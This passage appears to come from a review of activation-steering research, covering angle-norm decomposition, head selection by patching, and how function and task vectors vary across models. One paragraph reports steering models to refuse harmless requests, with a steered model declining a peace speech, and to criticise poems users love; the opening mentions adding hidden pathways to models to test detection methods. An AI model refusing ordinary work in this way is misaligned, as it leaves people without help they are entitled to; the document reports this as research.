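Researchers disagree about how often interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism in practice. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) provides a way to test methods for detecting these cases. The experiment modifies real models by adding pathways that have no effect on ordinary benchmark prompts, so researchers know which interventions succeed through the wrong mechanism.

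### Turning an activation and lengthening it

Adding a large vector turns the activation towards the concept direction and usually lengthens it. Shih's comparisons at equal length show that direction matters in Llama, but they don't separate these two effects. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) separates them by describing an activation x by its length r and its concept score c, the cosine of the angle between x and the concept direction s.

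Let v be the direction of whatever part of x is at right angles to s. A pure rotation to a chosen score γ gives

y = r·(γ·s + √(1 − γ²)·v)

Multiplying the result by a number β changes the length and leaves the angle alone. For an activation of length 10 at right angles to the concept, three ways of reaching a score of 0.7 look like this:

| Edit | Along the concept | At right angles | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
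| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Addition of 9.8·s | 9.8 | 10 | 14.0 |
| Rotation | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10 |
| Rotation, then β = 1.2 | 8.4 | 8.6 | 12 |

Adding a steering vector leaves the rest of the activation at its original size, while rotating the activation toward the concept without changing its length shrinks the rest by 29%.

Aparin and Gaintseva tested seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. Linear probes detected the concepts about as well from activations scaled to the same length as from the original activations. Probes that received only the length did little better than chance. The models therefore represent these concepts mainly in the direction of the activation.

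Length still affected how well the steered model worked. At a score of 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.2 reduced perplexity on Wikipedia text by a factor of about 1.8, while the measures of the concept changed by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. Steering to the same score by addition also did less damage than pure rotation. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that rotation leaves too little room for the other information the model needs. Their explanation is consistent with the shrinkage in the example.

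The evidence is less clear for ordinary steering, which adds the same vector to every token's activation. Shrinking the edited activation back to its original length made little difference. How the turn varied from token to token seemed to matter more than whether the edit preserved length. All the tests used one layer per model, at three quarters of its depth, and four values of β, so they don't give a rule for choosing the length in other settings.

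Steering can also follow the curved surface on which natural activations lie, instead of a circle. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this with steering along a straight line between two activations. A straight line can leave the surface even when both of its ends are on it.

### Using patches to choose where to steer

Patching can help with steering even if the two edits work differently, because it shows which components influence the output. But a style such as verse is spread over a whole reply, so researchers have no single pair of answers whose logits they could compare. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) instead compares the probabilities of two complete replies.

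1. Write 50 pairs of prompts that differ in a single word, such as "Respond in prose" and "Respond in verse", each followed by the same question.
2. Let the model answer both prompts, and keep the two replies.
3. Run the prose prompt again, but patch one attention head with its output from the verse prompt. Compute how probable each of the stored replies now is.
4. Score the head by the log probability of the verse reply minus that of the prose reply, averaged over the pairs.
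5. Repeat this for every head, rank them, and steer the top few percent together.

If patching one head gives log probabilities of −210 for the verse reply and −180 for the prose reply, that head scores −30. A head that gives −230 and −175 scores −55 and ranks lower. Both replies are fixed in advance, so ranking the heads doesn't require a judge.

The other two tasks were refusal and sycophancy. The refusal prompts came in pairs, such as a request for instructions to plant a flower and a request for instructions to plant a bomb. In the sycophancy pairs, a user who either loves or hates a haiku asks for a critique. Steering was supposed to make the model refuse harmless requests and criticise poems that the user loves. One steered model declined to write a speech promoting peace, on the grounds that the text might seem to glorify violence.

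Sankaranarayanan and colleagues compared patching with two other ways of choosing heads, at random or by how well a linear probe on each head separates the two kinds of reply. They steered three models with three types of edit, at ten strengths and with 12 shares of the heads. A reply counted as a success only if an LLM judge gave it the top grade for concept, relevance and fluency. The table shows the success rates for two of the edits in SOLAR-10.7B, averaged over the 120 combinations of strength and share.

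| Task and edit | Heads chosen by patching | By probes | At random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, adding a difference in means | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Sycophancy, adding a difference in means | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Verse, adding a difference in means | 0.46 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Refusal, overwriting with a scaled mean | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Sycophancy, overwriting with a scaled mean | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
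| Verse, overwriting with a scaled mean | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| Average over all models, tasks and edits | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

Patching has the best average, and its lead is clearest on verse when the edit is additive. Probes do better in two of the rows where the edit overwrites the heads. Estimating the patching effect from gradients, which takes less compute and is similar to the attribution that Templeton and colleagues used, also averages 0.40. Setting heads to zero instead of patching them produces a ranking no better than chance, at 0.26.

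These averages include many steering strengths that nobody would choose. At the best setting, adding a difference in means to at most 9% of the heads succeeded on 94–100% of prompts for every model and task except refusal in SOLAR, where it reached 64%. But the researchers built the vectors, ranked the heads and picked the settings on the same 50 pairs. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse, depending on the model.

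Steering may also not depend much on which heads are selected. On the original sycophancy prompts, steering a random 3% of the heads could succeed every time. Adding the vector to all heads at its natural strength often worked about as well as amplifying it in the selected ones, though it sometimes made replies less fluent or relevant. Steering all heads also reduced accuracy only slightly on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while the smallest selected sets tended to cause the largest losses. So although patching finds influential heads, a strong edit concentrated on them can do more harm than a weak edit spread across all heads.

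### How much the results vary between models

Function vectors rely on a few attention heads carrying the task, and Da Silva and colleagues tested whether this holds across model families. They also tested task vectors, which they took from the activation at one layer after five worked examples. Writing a task vector into a prompt without examples is a one-layer patch, so the results are direct evidence on whether a copied activation is enough to make the model perform the task.

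The benchmark was each model's accuracy with five examples in the prompt, on 11 tasks such as antonyms, capitals and translation. The table gives the percentage of model-task pairs in which steering without examples recovered a given share of that accuracy.

| Method | Half | Three quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47 | 37 | 20 | 12 |
| Function vector, best settings | 76 | 68 | 52 | 28 |
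| Task vector, best layer | 69 | 54 | 35 | 16 |

A copied activation can therefore carry a task by itself, but in nearly a third of the cases it recovered less than half of the accuracy even at the best layer. Da Silva and colleagues took the best result for each combination of model and task. The useful layers varied widely, so a user who had to fix the layer in advance would often do worse.

The number of heads needed also varied. For naming capitals, Mistral 7B v0.3 needed 128 of its 1,024 heads before the function vector had an effect, and it kept improving up to 512. Translation from English generally needed more heads than translation into English. Models with further training after pretraining did better with function vectors but worse with task vectors. Da Silva and colleagues compared the models' sizes, attention types and other design choices but found no pattern that explained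 the differences.

Nadaf found similarly large gaps between models with vectors built from mean differences in the residual stream. Steering reached 8.5% accuracy in base Llama-3.1-8B and 90.2% in base Gemma-2-9B on naming a word's broader category, such as "animal" for "dog". How well a model did without examples or steering was a good predictor of how well it did with steering, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87 across tasks. This suggests that the vectors mostly bring out abilities the model already has.

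Model families also differed in how they reached the answer. On some tasks where the logit lens did not reveal the right answer before steering, adding the vector made it readable in Mistral's intermediate layers. Steering worked just as well on such tasks in Llama and Gemma, but the readings from their intermediate layers hardly changed.
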